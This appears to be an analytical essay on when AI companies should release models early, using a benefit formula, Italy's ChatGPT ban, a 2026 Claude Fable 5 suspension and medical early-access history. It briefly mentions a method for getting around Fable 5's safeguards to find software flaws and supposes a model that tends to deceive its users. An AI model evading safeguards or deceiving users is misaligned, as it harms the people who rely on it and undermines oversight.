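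The number of people who need access depends on the kind of benefit. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer, so a few well-chosen partners can protect millions of people. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the organizations it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A tool that describes photos helps only the people who can use it, so targeted access works better for cybersecurity than for assistive tools.

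The test also helps outsiders judge motive. If a company cites a small group's urgent need but could have limited the release to that group, the need doesn't explain why it released the model to everyone. That alone doesn't prove competitive haste, since the company may have lacked the staff to check applicants.

Checking applicants is slow, and many people with a real need are likely to miss out. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools. About 200 organizations had Mythos at the time. Small hospitals and volunteer programmers are harder to vet than Apple or Microsoft, and often have the fewest other defenses. Adding partners also makes a leak more likely, as Solaiman and colleagues warned in 2019, so a company can have a good safety reason for turning away people who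 need its model.

The company also decides who counts as needing early access. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among Glasswing's 11 launch partners, and all four had invested in Anthropic or agreed to. They make software and hardware that much of the world depends on, so a neutral judge might have chosen them too. Outsiders could judge the selection better if Anthropic published how many organizations had asked for access and why it refused the others. Regulators and ethics boards usually have a say in which patients get early access to unapproved drugs, but an AI company can largely choose its early users itself.

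## Counting the benefits that an early release adds

A company choosing between general release now and six more weeks of limited access needs to know what ordinary users would lose by waiting. They would lose less than the model is worth to them, because most would use another product in the meantime, and a rival might soon offer something just as good.

### What users lose when a company waits

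Suppose a company can release a model today or d days from now. The counterfactual benefit of releasing it today is

B = N × v × [s + (1 − σ)(d − s)].

- N is the number of people who would use the model.
- v is what each of them would gain per day compared with the next-best product.
- s is the number of days until a rival offers an equally good model. If no rival does so during the delay, s equals d.
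- σ is the share of users who could switch to the rival's model.

The expression in square brackets is the number of days of benefit the average user loses. Everyone goes without the benefit for the first s days, and after that only the people who can't switch still go without it.

Suppose a company is considering a 60-day delay to a product that would give ten million users $2 of benefit each per day. If users had no alternative, releasing now would add $1.2 billion in benefit. But if a rival would catch up after 20 days and 80% of users could then switch, the average user would lose 20 + 0.2 × 40 = 28 days of benefit to the delay, and releasing now would add only $560 million.

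Suppose also that the model might cause an accident costing $50 billion, and that 60 more days of work would cut the chance from 3% to 1%. Waiting then avoids $1 billion of harm on average. The company should therefore release now if the benefit of early release is the naive figure of $1.2 billion, but wait if it is $560 million.

An outsider can use the formula without exact numbers. In this example, releasing now is better only if the average user would otherwise lose more than 50 days. If the rival arrives on day 20, that happens only if fewer than a quarter of users can switch. If 80% can switch, it happens only if the rival is more than 47 days away.

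The formula can mislead if some users benefit much more than others. Suppose the 20% who can't switch are hospitals and other organizations that get 70% of the total benefit. The loss is then equivalent to 20 + 0.7 × 40 = 48 days, or $960 million. σ should therefore be the share of the benefit that people could get elsewhere. And v should include only gains that a delay destroys, not those it postpones.

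### The same rival on both sides

The verdict changes back if the rival's model is just as dangerous, because the rival's launch on day 20 could cause the same accident and waiting would then prevent less harm. If the harm prevented shrinks in the same proportion as the benefit (28/60), waiting avoids only about $467 million in harm.

| Where the rival counts | Benefit of releasing now | Harm avoided by waiting | Better choice |
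|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | $1.2 billion | $1 billion | Release |
| Benefits only | $560 million | $1 billion | Wait |
| Harms only | $1.2 billion | $467 million | Release |
| Benefits and harms | $560 million | $467 million | Release |

Benefits and harms need the same baseline because both are measured by comparing a future in which the company releases today with one in which it waits. If a rival launches on day 20 of the wait, people can use the rival's model for both good and bad purposes.

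If the rival's effect is counted for both benefit and harm, the benefit is still 1.2 times the harm, as it is without a rival. So a rival that reduces both by the same proportion makes the decision matter less but doesn't change which choice is better. "Others will release it anyway" favors an early release only if rivals would replace more of the harm than of the benefit. A company that applies this argument only to harms more than doubles the apparent advantage of an early release, and a critic who applies it only to benefits makes the opposite mistake.

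Harms and benefits often don't shrink equally, though:

- **Attackers may switch more easily than other users.** An office may have a year's contract with one supplier, while a criminal can use whatever works. If every attacker could switch on day 20, waiting would avoid only a third of the harm, or $333 million.
- **The rival may have better safeguards.** Honest users could then switch but attackers couldn't, so waiting would still avoid nearly the whole $1 billion.
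- **The danger may come from a fault in the company's own model,** such as a tendency to deceive its users. A rival's launch doesn't repair that fault, and if the rival's model has a different one, there are two chances of an accident.
- **The rival may react.** If an early release makes the rival cut its own testing short, the extra harm from the rival's model is also a cost of the early release. If the rival would slow down when the company does, s is longer than the rival's current launch plan suggests.

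### Italy without ChatGPT

Governments have twice taken a leading AI product away from people who were using it, so outsiders can observe what users lost instead of assuming it. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the end of March 2023 and lifted the ban four weeks later.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared four workdays before Italy's ban with four after it, and subtracted the change among users in Austria, France and Spain from the change in Italy. This removes the effect of anything common to all four countries, such as the approach of Easter.

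On an average day, about 23% of users did some productive work on the site. After the ban, the Italian share rose by 0.6 percentage points relative to the other countries, with a margin of error of 1.5 points. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a 4% fall in activity to a 9% rise.

Two narrower results were clearer. The share of Italian users who closed an "issue," meaning a reported bug or task, fell by about a third. But less experienced users became about 8% more likely to do productive work, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's wrong answers had been costing beginners time, or that it had simply distracted them. For these users v may have been negative, at least for a few days in 2023. (They counted anyone who had opened an account in 2017 or later as less experienced, which is a rough measure.)

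Other estimates for the same ban differ widely. The first version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), used a much smaller sample and reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two business days. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that Italian developers' productivity immediately fell by 8.7%. A company could pick whichever figure suited its argument, so outsiders should ask what the other estimates were.

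The ban also affected financial analysts. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared Italian analysts with foreign analysts covering the same companies. The Italians issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban, and forecasts became less accurate. The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell shares also widened, so the ban hurt investors who may never have used ChatGPT.

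The largest estimate in money comes from share prices. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, an earlier working paper by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), found that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to the technology did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in less exposed ones. Profit lost during the four-week ban can't explain a gap that large, because a company worth 20 times its yearly profit earns only about 0.4% of its value in four weeks. Investors may have expected the ban to last much longer or to spread to other AI tools, or other news may have hit the same companies.

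The small effect on programmers doesn't show that AI was useless to them, because they still had access to it. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, stayed available. (Kreitmeir and Raschky also mention Google's Bard, but it wasn't yet open to users in Italy.) Searches for VPNs and use of the Tor network, both of which hide a user's location, also jumped. Such evasion is common, and *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) found that scientists used ChatGPT more in countries where it was prohibited.

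Substitutes also reduce what users lose when a release is delayed, so an estimate of B should allow for them. VPNs are different, because nobody can use one to reach an unreleased model. *Beyond Code* points out that averaging over people who evaded the ban makes the ban's effect look smaller. If a quarter of developers evaded it, an average fall of 8.7% would mean a fall of 11.6% among the rest. But the Italians suddenly lost a tool they had built into their work, which is more disruptive than getting a new one late.

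### Fable 5 off the market

In June 2026, a US government order led to customers losing access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived on June 12 and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to make sure it complied. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that access began to return on July 1.

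This was closer to a delayed release than the Italian ban was. Few customers can have come to depend on Fable 5 after three days, and customers could go back to the older Claude models they had used the week before. So they lost roughly what they would have lost if Anthropic had launched two and a half weeks later.

There seems to be no published estimate of that loss, or of how many customers switched to another company. The loss would be harder to measure than in Italy, because Anthropic disabled the models in every country and left no unaffected country for comparison. A researcher could instead compare kinds of work. If Fable 5 was much better than the older models at long programming tasks but no better at translation, programmers should have lost more than translators. Sales records from a marketplace such as OpenRouter could show whether customers went back to an older Claude or moved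 to a rival.

Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic saw, the method found a few minor, already known flaws, and Anthropic said other public models could find them without any such trick. Comparing Fable 5 with its rivals is fair for those flaws. By the same comparison, customers who only wanted to find simple flaws lost nothing when Fable 5 became unavailable. The government may have been worried about harder tasks, at which Fable 5 was better than its rivals. On those tasks, both the danger and the benefit would have been larger.

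The withdrawal also had some benefit. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, reported that the models came back with a new classifier to block attempts to exploit software flaws. This improvement counts as a benefit of the withdrawal only if Anthropic couldn't have added the classifier while customers kept using the models. If it could have, the withdrawal only prevented whatever harm attackers would have done before the classifier was ready.

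### What people would accept to give up AI

Economists can estimate the value of a cheap or free product by asking people how much money they would need to give it up for a month. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson reported in The Wall Street Journal in August 2025 that American users of generative AI wanted $98 on average. With about 82 million users, that comes to $97 billion a year.

This figure measures the value of having generative AI at all, while a delay deprives people only of the improvement over what they already have. A company that quoted it as the loss from delay would overstate that loss. $98 a month is about $3.20 a day, so the $2 a day in the invented example would mean that a single new model added more than 60% of what all existing AI tools together were worth to the average user. If the model added 10%, v would be 32 cents and the benefit of releasing now would fall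 from $560 million to about $90 million.

The answers are also uncertain measures of what people want. Respondents can name any price if they know nobody will pay them to stop, so the better surveys actually pay some of them to do so. Averages depend heavily on the few people who ask for thousands of dollars.

The payment people would demand to give up AI may partly reflect fear of falling behind. In 2023, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students wanted $59 on average to leave TikTok for four weeks while others stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at their university leave, themselves included. A student might similarly demand a lot to give up AI while classmates keep it, and much less if nobody had it. A delayed release keeps the model from the whole class, so asking students how much they would need to be paid to give it up alone would overstate the loss.

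However, such surveys leave out most of what employers gain, and they leave out what people gain from software that someone else has repaired with AI. For Claude Mythos, those gains would make up most of the total benefit.

Companies could measure v more directly by letting customers try the old and new models under neutral names, then offering them various sums to go back to the old one. Anthropic had an unusual opportunity to do something similar in June 2026, when its customers had just tried Fable 5 and lost access to it.

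### From test scores to patients

Companies can argue most plausibly in medicine that delaying a release will lead to deaths, and AI now diagnoses difficult cases very well in tests. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in Science of its system MAI-DxO. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system simulates a panel of clinical experts, decides what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revises its diagnosis as results come in.

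EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

| Correct diagnoses | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from a medical journal | 83% | 36% with reference works, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The cases were simulated, and each physician worked alone, without the specialists a hospital would call in for a difficult patient. The study therefore measures how often the system finds the right diagnosis but doesn't show how many patients would recover because doctors used it.

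The difference can be large. Suppose that doctors with their usual colleagues and tests correctly diagnose 700 of 1,000 emergency patients. If the AI is right about 80% of the other 300, it finds 240 diagnoses that the doctors missed. (This is generous, since cases that a whole team misses are probably harder than average.) Suppose the doctors believe it in half of these cases, and an earlier diagnosis changes the outcome for a third of those patients. Then 40 patients are better off. The AI would also be wrong about 140 of the 700 patients whom the doctors had diagnosed correctly. If it misled the doctors in a tenth of these cases and a third of those patients suffered for it, about 5 would be worse off. The net gain is about 35 patients in 1,000, compared with the 330 one would estimate from the gap of 33 percentage points between the two scores.

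Even 35 patients in 1,000 would be an enormous benefit across a country, but an earlier release brings that benefit forward only if hospitals are ready to use the system. Microsoft first announced a score of about 85% on the journal cases in June 2025. Sixteen months later, it was still planning its study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and hadn't given a start date. Patients in that study would talk to the system while physicians evaluated them independently.

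Other researchers have tested AI in conditions closer to ordinary care. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes an April study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess. In its opening example, a patient with a blood clot in the lungs gets worse, and an AI's review of the records suggests that a history of lupus may be the real cause. The article still places routine use in the not-too-distant future.

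If hospitals need a year of trials and training before they can use a new model, releasing it 60 days early helps patients only if those preparations also start 60 days early. A company could start them by giving the model to a few hospitals while it finishes its safeguards. So the benefit to patients is a good reason for early trials but a much weaker one for early general release.

### The case that delay is deadly

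The most forceful argument for speed concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, rather than today's products. The philosopher Nick Bostrom hopes it could cure all diseases and reverse aging. About 170,000 people die every day, so if a launch would prevent most of these deaths, a 60-day delay would result in up to ten million more deaths.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make. The operation may kill her at once, but without it her chance of dying adds up day by day.

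His simplest calculation compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes they would keep the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for the rest of their lives, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as

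(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

A more realistic choice is between launching now and launching later, when the technology is safer. Each year of waiting costs about 2.5% of people their chance of a much longer life, because they die first. Waiting is worthwhile as long as a year of safety work reduces the risk by more than enough to make up for this. If the risk falls by a constant percentage each year, Bostrom's basic assumptions imply launching once it has fallen to

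P* = (m₀ − m₁)/(k + m₀),

where m₀ = 1/40 is today's yearly death rate, m₁ = 1/1,400 is the rate after a successful launch, and k is the speed at which the risk falls (if it halves each year, k = ln 2). This gives the following waits:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk is now 20% | Wait if risk is now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 14 years |
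| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |

Bostrom finds that the best wait before launch is short when safety work is very fast, because the danger soon passes. It is also short when safety work is very slow and the risk isn't extreme, because waiting achieves little. Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the wait, since most of the extra years of life a launch could bring lie far ahead, but can shorten it if life after the launch would be much better. Giving priority to the worst-off also shortens the wait, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time left.

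He also expects safety researchers to learn fastest just after they have the finished system, when they can test it directly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth."

This gives little support to a company that wants to cut short the last tests of a finished model. Bostrom thinks waiting is most valuable at the end of development, unless the risk is already low. His calculation also treats humanity as making one decision. If a rival would reach superintelligence a month later, one company's haste can bring the cures forward by at most a month, and the danger it adds must also be compared with the danger the rival would create anyway. The company would also have to explain how releasing an office assistant in September instead of October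 brings superintelligence closer.

### Replies to Bostrom

In the forum thread *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one critic wrote that the calculation assumes away most moral and practical problems, has "close to zero relevance for policy," and will still be used as a slogan for going faster. The critic also objected that people care about more than how long they live. Bostrom answered that he was only working out one part of a more complicated moral view, not defending this one as correct.

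Other critics pointed out that the same arithmetic would favor killing 97% of people so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 is 42. Bostrom's simple model is meant to show only that average life expectancy would rise, not that such a risk is acceptable. So the 97% figure can't justify a launch without a further argument about fairness and risk.

Attitudes to risk greatly affect how much risk is acceptable. Few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Bostrom accounts for this by counting each extra year for less than the one before, and sets the strength of this effect at 0.26, a typical value from health economics. If we treat the 40 and 1,400 years as certain, this lowers the acceptable risk in the simple calculation only from 97% to 93%. A strength of 0.9 would lower it to 30%. Health economists estimate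 this strength from choices about ordinary lifespans, so it is hard to know whether their estimates apply to a choice about living for more than a thousand years.

Bostrom also counts only people who are alive now and leaves future generations for later work. Including them could reverse the conclusion. Suppose that people not yet born would live 1,000 times as many years in total as everyone alive today. The 2.5% that the present generation loses from a year's delay would then be about 1/40,000 of what is at stake, so waiting a year would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than that. Bostrom cites his own earlier work showing that even very long delays can be best when future generations count. Supporters of his approach reply that governments rarely give much weight to people who may live thousands of years from now, and that it seems wrong to let billions of living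 people die for their sake.

Age doesn't determine people's views either. By Bostrom's reasoning, older people should want an earlier launch than younger ones. But Haggstrom, who is 58, writes in *Full speed ahead* that he finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

Specialized AI or ordinary medical research may also be a safer way to get the cures. Bostrom accepts that if either produced effective treatments for aging, people could reasonably wait much longer for superintelligence. In the formula for B, those treatments would be the next-best product, and v would be only the benefit that superintelligence adds beyond them.

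The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient with heart disease can decide for herself whether to risk an operation, and a failed operation could kill only her. A company that launched superintelligence would take the risk for about eight billion people, including those who would rather wait.

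## Early access to unproven medicines

Doctors and drug regulators have dealt with claims of urgent benefit for decades. A patient who is likely to die before a drug's trials end may want to take it now, even though nobody knows whether it works. Before 1987 the FDA allowed such treatment only informally (Federal Register, 2009). Since then it has had written rules, and researchers have measured some of the results.

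### The rules for compassionate use

Compassionate use, which US law calls expanded access, means giving a seriously ill patient an unapproved drug outside a trial. The FDA has to find that a request meets four conditions, which Stanford University's *Expanded Access Programs* lists. Each condition corresponds to part of an urgent-benefit claim.

1. The patient has a serious or immediately life-threatening disease. FDA's *Expanded Access* defines the second kind as a stage at which death is reasonably likely within months, or premature death is likely without early treatment. For these patients, a delay destroys the benefit instead of postponing it.
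2. No comparable or satisfactory treatment is available. This limits access to cases in which the counterfactual benefit could be large.
3. The possible benefit justifies the possible risk, given how ill the patient is. The same drug can be a reasonable gamble for one patient and a reckless one for another.
4. Access won't interfere with the trials that could lead to the drug's approval. However urgent one patient's need is, it can't stop researchers from finding out whether the drug works for everyone else.

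The rules also limit the price. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a company may recover only the direct costs of making the drug available, not its spending on research. The company must renew its permission to charge at least once a year, and must tell the FDA which development milestones it plans to meet in the next year. Hobson (2016) writes in *The Accidental Ethicist* that in practice companies usually give the drugs away.

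Suppose a company could charge the full approved price for a drug before approval and make a profit of $50,000 a year on each patient. With 2,000 early patients, it would make $100 million a year. It would then have a reason to call every case urgent, and less reason to finish its trials. If it can charge only its direct costs, it earns nothing from these patients, so its claim that they need the drug is easier to believe. It may still want good publicity, but early access can also hurt the company. Shares in Chimerix, a small company, fell after an Ebola patient who had taken its experimental drug died.

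### Why Right to Try changed so little

The Right to Try Act, which President Trump signed on May 30, 2018, lets some patients get unapproved drugs without the FDA's permission. Patients qualify if they have a life-threatening disease, have run out of approved treatments and can't join a trial. The drug must have passed the first stage of human testing, and a doctor and the company must agree. KFF Health News' *Young Boy’s Struggle To Survive Sparked Push For Drugs For Terminally Ill* reported that an executive at the Goldwater Institute, a libertarian group that campaigned for such laws, had argued that dying patients shouldn't need a "permission slip" from the FDA.

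If the FDA had been the main obstacle, many patients would probably have used the new route. But the FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists only 12 drugs up to the end of 2022, 4 in 2023 and 5 in 2024, and a drug used in several years may appear more than once. The agency doesn't publish the number of patients. Trump has said that the law saved thousands of lives, but *No Evidence for Trump’s Right to Try Claim* (2026) reports that the White House offered no support for this.

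Far more patients use the older route. FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data* shows that the agency received 17,964 requests for single patients in fiscal years 2019 to 2023 and allowed 99% of them. But a request reaches the FDA only after a doctor has decided to apply and the company has agreed to supply the drug, so the 99% leaves out patients turned down before that point. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, told FactCheck.org that companies refuse far more often than the agency does.

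Right to Try doesn't require companies to grant requests either. Large companies have little reason to avoid the FDA, since they need its approval to sell the drug later. The agency can see confidential safety data from other companies' trials and ask for changes to a risky treatment plan. It used to answer emergency requests by phone, usually at once, and other requests in a median of four days, so this independent check took little of the time dying patients had left.

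Supporters can point to some benefits. *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* quotes Jeffrey Singer of the Cato Institute, who backed the law. He now says it failed, but he credits the campaign with making compassionate use better known and simpler to apply for. A Houston doctor testified in 2016 that he had treated 78 cancer patients with a radioactive drug under a similar Texas law. The FDA approved a drug of that type in January 2018, so those patients probably got a useful treatment early.

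### AZT and the AIDS activists

People with AIDS pushed for written rules. In a typical trial, some patients get a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors know who. The writer and activist Larry Kramer called this inhumane in a 1987 speech, telling his audience that "two-thirds of this room could be dead in less than five years."

The first large trial of AZT, an antiviral drug, had 282 patients with AIDS or a closely related condition. By September 1986, 19 of the 137 patients on placebo had died, compared with 1 of the 145 on AZT. The researchers stopped the trial and offered everyone the drug. The FDA then let more than 4,000 other patients take it before approving it in March 1987. If AZT helped them half as much as it had helped the trial's patients, early access prevented a few hundred deaths before the approval.

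This is the strongest success in the history of early access, but most of those 4,000 patients got AZT after a trial had shown it worked. Early access spared them only the months of paperwork between the result and the approval.

AZT's benefit also depended on how ill people were. The Concorde trial, whose full results appeared in 1994, took infected people without symptoms and compared starting the drug at once with waiting until they became ill. After three years, 92% of those who started at once were alive, compared with 94% of those who waited. Doctors also learned that less than half the original dose worked about as well, with milder side effects. Very sick patients had been right to demand the drug immediately, but their need did not justify rushing it to everyone with the virus.

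The activists had a good answer to the worry that early access would interfere with trials. Some patients who could get a drug only by joining a trial shared their pills or paid a chemist to find out whether they were on placebo. The activists argued that if people with no other option could get the drug separately, those who joined trials would be more willing to follow the rules.

### Abigail Burroughs and the right to take the risk

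The next major case concerned whether dying patients have a constitutional right to try experimental drugs. Abigail Burroughs was 21 and had head and neck cancer. She campaigned for access to Erbitux, then an experimental drug, and died in June 2001 without getting it, according to *Going "social" to access experimental and potentially life-saving treatment*. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance, which sued the FDA.

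The Abigail Alliance argued that terminally ill patients with no approved options had a right to take a drug that had passed the first stage of human testing, and that the government couldn't forbid a company to sell it to them. In May 2006 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington agreed, two to one. In August 2007 the full court reversed that decision, eight to two, in *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach*. The majority found no such right in American history and tradition, since governments had long regulated dangerous drugs, and left it to Congress to balance the risks. The dissenters compared the claim to self-defense and argued that the government needed a compelling reason to stop a person from trying to save her own life.

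Their argument from autonomy is strongest when the patient has little to lose. Suppose she expects to live six months, and a drug has a 10% chance of giving her five more years and a 30% chance of costing her three months. On average she gains

0.1 × 60 − 0.3 × 3 = 5.1 months.

The patient might still refuse, but it is hard to see why anyone else should refuse for her. However, a drug at this stage has gone through only small safety tests, so neither she nor her doctor knows whether the chance of success is 10% or zero. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved, and easy access also attracts people who sell false hope.

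A win for the Alliance might not have helped Burroughs, because it would have given patients a right only against the government, and the companies developing the drugs had also turned her down. The FDA approved Erbitux for her type of cancer in March 2006, after a trial in which adding it to radiation lengthened median survival from 29 to 49 months. Those patients' cancer had not spread to distant parts of the body, so the result can't show whether the drug would have saved her.

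### Josh Hardy and Chimerix

In 2014 the fight moved from the courts to social media. Chimerix, which had 55 employees, was testing an antiviral drug called brincidofovir. It had supplied the drug for compassionate use until the government funding for this ran out in 2012, and had refused hundreds of requests since. One came from the doctors of Josh Hardy, a seven-year-old who had caught a deadly adenovirus infection while being treated for cancer. His mother posted an appeal on Facebook on March 6. On March 10 alone, the company's executives and board members received 15,000 emails and 3,000 phone calls.

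Kenneth Moch, Chimerix's chief executive, told Hobson that his job had been "saving many Joshes." He thought the quickest way to do that was to finish a large trial already under way of whether the drug could prevent a different virus, cytomegalovirus, in adults. He asked how Chimerix could refuse other patients if it made an exception for one boy. Other patients had needed the drug just as badly, but they lacked Josh's advantages. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan, one of the company's few public supporters, pointed out that Josh was cute, owned a puppy, and had parents who were good on television.

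In less than 36 hours, Chimerix and the FDA arranged a new trial in which every patient got the drug, and Josh was the first. He recovered from the infection but remained weak, and he died in September 2016 at age 10. Moch lost his job within a month of the campaign.

By August 2015, 200 people had joined the new trial, and fewer than 40% of the first 85 had died. Earlier reports had put the death rate from such infections as high as 80%. The difference is less impressive than it looks because the trial had no comparison group and the 80% figure was the worst on record rather than typical.

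The trial Moch had wanted to protect failed. *A Randomized, Double-Blind, Placebo-Controlled Phase 3 Trial of Oral Brincidofovir* (2019) reports the results for 452 patients who had received stem cell transplants:

| | Brincidofovir | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious cytomegalovirus infection, or missing data | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| Serious side effects | 57.1% | 37.6% |
| Died within 24 weeks | 15.5% | 10.1% |

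The difference in deaths could be chance, but the drug clearly didn't prevent the infection. It looks more promising against Josh's virus. *Treating Adenovirus Infection in Transplant Populations* (Narsana, Ha and Ho, 2025) describes a trial with 48 patients in which 14% of those taking brincidofovir twice a week died, compared with 39% on placebo. These groups were also too small to rule out chance, and half of the patients on this dose developed a dangerous immune reaction in the gut, compared with 17% on placebo. An injected version seems to avoid the gut problems. The FDA has approved the drug only for smallpox, in June 2021 (FDA, *Approval Package*, 2021).

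Moch couldn't have known in March 2014 that the trial would fail. But anyone who turns away a patient today to help more patients later should discount the later benefit by the chance that it never comes. If Moch thought the trial had a 60% chance of success, a thousand future patients should have counted as 600. Those 600 would still outweigh one boy if helping him put the trial at risk. But the solution Chimerix found in 36 hours suggests that it didn't.

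### Deaths that nobody counts

Economists have a more general argument for faster access. Officials who want to avoid blame will be too cautious, because the victims of a harmful drug they approve are identifiable and can sue, while people who die waiting for them to approve a good one usually don't know that it would have saved them.

In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs work. In 1973, Sam Peltzman tried to measure how much patients had lost because of this requirement. He found that the number of new drugs a year had fallen by more than half, with little sign that the missing drugs would have been worse than those that reached the market. He estimated that patients' net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

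Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before the law passed, and that it also fell in Britain, though less steeply. Another weakness is that Peltzman judged the quality of drugs partly by whether doctors kept prescribing them. This works only if doctors can tell from their own patients which drugs help, and in the next case they couldn't.

### When wide access hides the answer

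In the late 1980s doctors began to treat breast cancer with doses of chemotherapy high enough to destroy the bone marrow, which they restored with marrow taken from the patient beforehand. The first results looked good, but the patients were younger and healthier than average. In 1993 a California jury ordered an insurer to pay $89 million to the family of a woman whose transplant it had refused to cover, and other insurers became much more willing to pay for the treatment.

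A woman who could get a transplant from her own hospital had little reason to join a trial that gave her a 50% chance of not getting one. Roughly 30,000 American women had the treatment over about a decade, only about 1,000 of them in randomized trials. One trial, run from Philadelphia, took seven years to enroll 553 women with advanced cancer. Over the decade, doctors gave transplants to that many women every nine or ten weeks on average.

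In that trial, reported in 2000, 32% of the women who had transplants were alive after three years, against 38% of those who had ordinary chemotherapy. Most other trials found no survival benefit either, and the researcher behind the most favorable results admitted to misconduct. In 1989 about a fifth of transplant patients died within 100 days, though this fell to about 5% by 1995. Wide access to transplants harmed many of the women who had them and delayed by years the evidence that would have spared others that harm.

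The same thing happened much faster in 2020, when the FDA allowed hospitals across the country to start treating COVID-19 patients in April with convalescent plasma, the antibody-rich part of the blood of people who had recovered. By the end of August, more than 94,000 patients had received it in a program led by the Mayo Clinic. The program had no untreated group, so researchers compared patients given plasma with many antibodies to patients given plasma with few. About 22% of the first group died within 30 days, compared with about 30% of the second. This comparison couldn't show whether any plasma was better than none, but many people took it as proof that plasma worked.

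Britain instead tested plasma in a randomized trial of 11,558 hospital patients, and 24% died in both the group that got plasma and the group that didn't. About eight times as many Americans got plasma as took part in the British trial, but the British trial settled whether it helped hospital patients. Later trials suggested that plasma helps if people get it early. In one trial of about 1,200 patients who weren't yet in hospital, it cut the share later admitted from 6.3% to 2.9%. The American program had mostly treated people who were already too ill to benefit.

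Plasma seldom caused serious harm, so the main loss was knowledge. An emergency program can avoid that loss when supplies are short. If there is enough for only half the patients, doctors can choose among equally needy patients by lottery and compare the two groups afterwards.

### What happens to compassionate-use patients

Compassionate use has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Doctors have to report serious side effects that seem to come from the drug, but not much else. An FDA official told Hobson that the program exists to give people drugs, not to test the drugs. As a result, little is known about the benefits, including how many patients survive.

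*Characterizing expanded access and compassionate use programs for experimental drugs* examined 398 programs in a public register. Only 2% had reported results in the register. Of the 210 drugs the programs offered, 76% had won FDA approval, compared with one in ten drugs that enter human trials. The rate is probably higher because companies tend to open such programs late, for drugs that already look promising. A drug's approval also doesn't show that it helped the people who took it early.

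Compassionate use has done little known harm to drug development. An FDA review of almost 9,000 requests found two cases in which a patient's bad reaction had interrupted a company's trials, and both trials resumed within months. These figures don't include harm to the patients themselves, which is hard to separate from the effects of their illness.

The lung cancer drug Iressa shows how hard it is to judge such a program as a whole. About 35,000 patients got it before approval, according to KFF Health News. The FDA approved it in 2003, but a trial with 1,692 patients then found no clear survival benefit, and in 2005 the agency restricted it to patients it already seemed to be helping. Researchers had meanwhile discovered that it works mainly in tumors with a particular mutation, and in 2015 the FDA approved it again for patients with that mutation. Most of the 35,000 probably gained nothing,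 while a minority got early access to a very good drug, and nobody knew at the time which patients would benefit.

### Cancer drugs with accelerated approval

Since 1992 the FDA has also been able to approve a drug for general sale on early signs such as a shrinking tumor, if the company promises further trials to confirm the benefit. This accelerated approval resembles the general release of an AI model more than compassionate use does, because any doctor can prescribe the drug and the company can charge full price.

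It also offers the best measurement of what early access adds. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) studied 90 accelerated approvals from 2012 to 2020. They estimated how many years of life older Americans gained because they could get each drug before its regular approval or withdrawal.

Early access gave about 179,000 patients a total of about 76,000 more years of life, an average of five months each. But three of the 90 approvals, all for melanoma or lung cancer, accounted for 68% of the gain. Randomized trials had shown longer survival for 27 of the 90 and no survival benefit for 30, and had not settled the question for the other 33. Nearly half of the patients took drugs for uses without a survival benefit, and patients with lymphoma seem to have lost years of life on balance. Early access cost Medicare, the public insurance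 program for older people, an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained.

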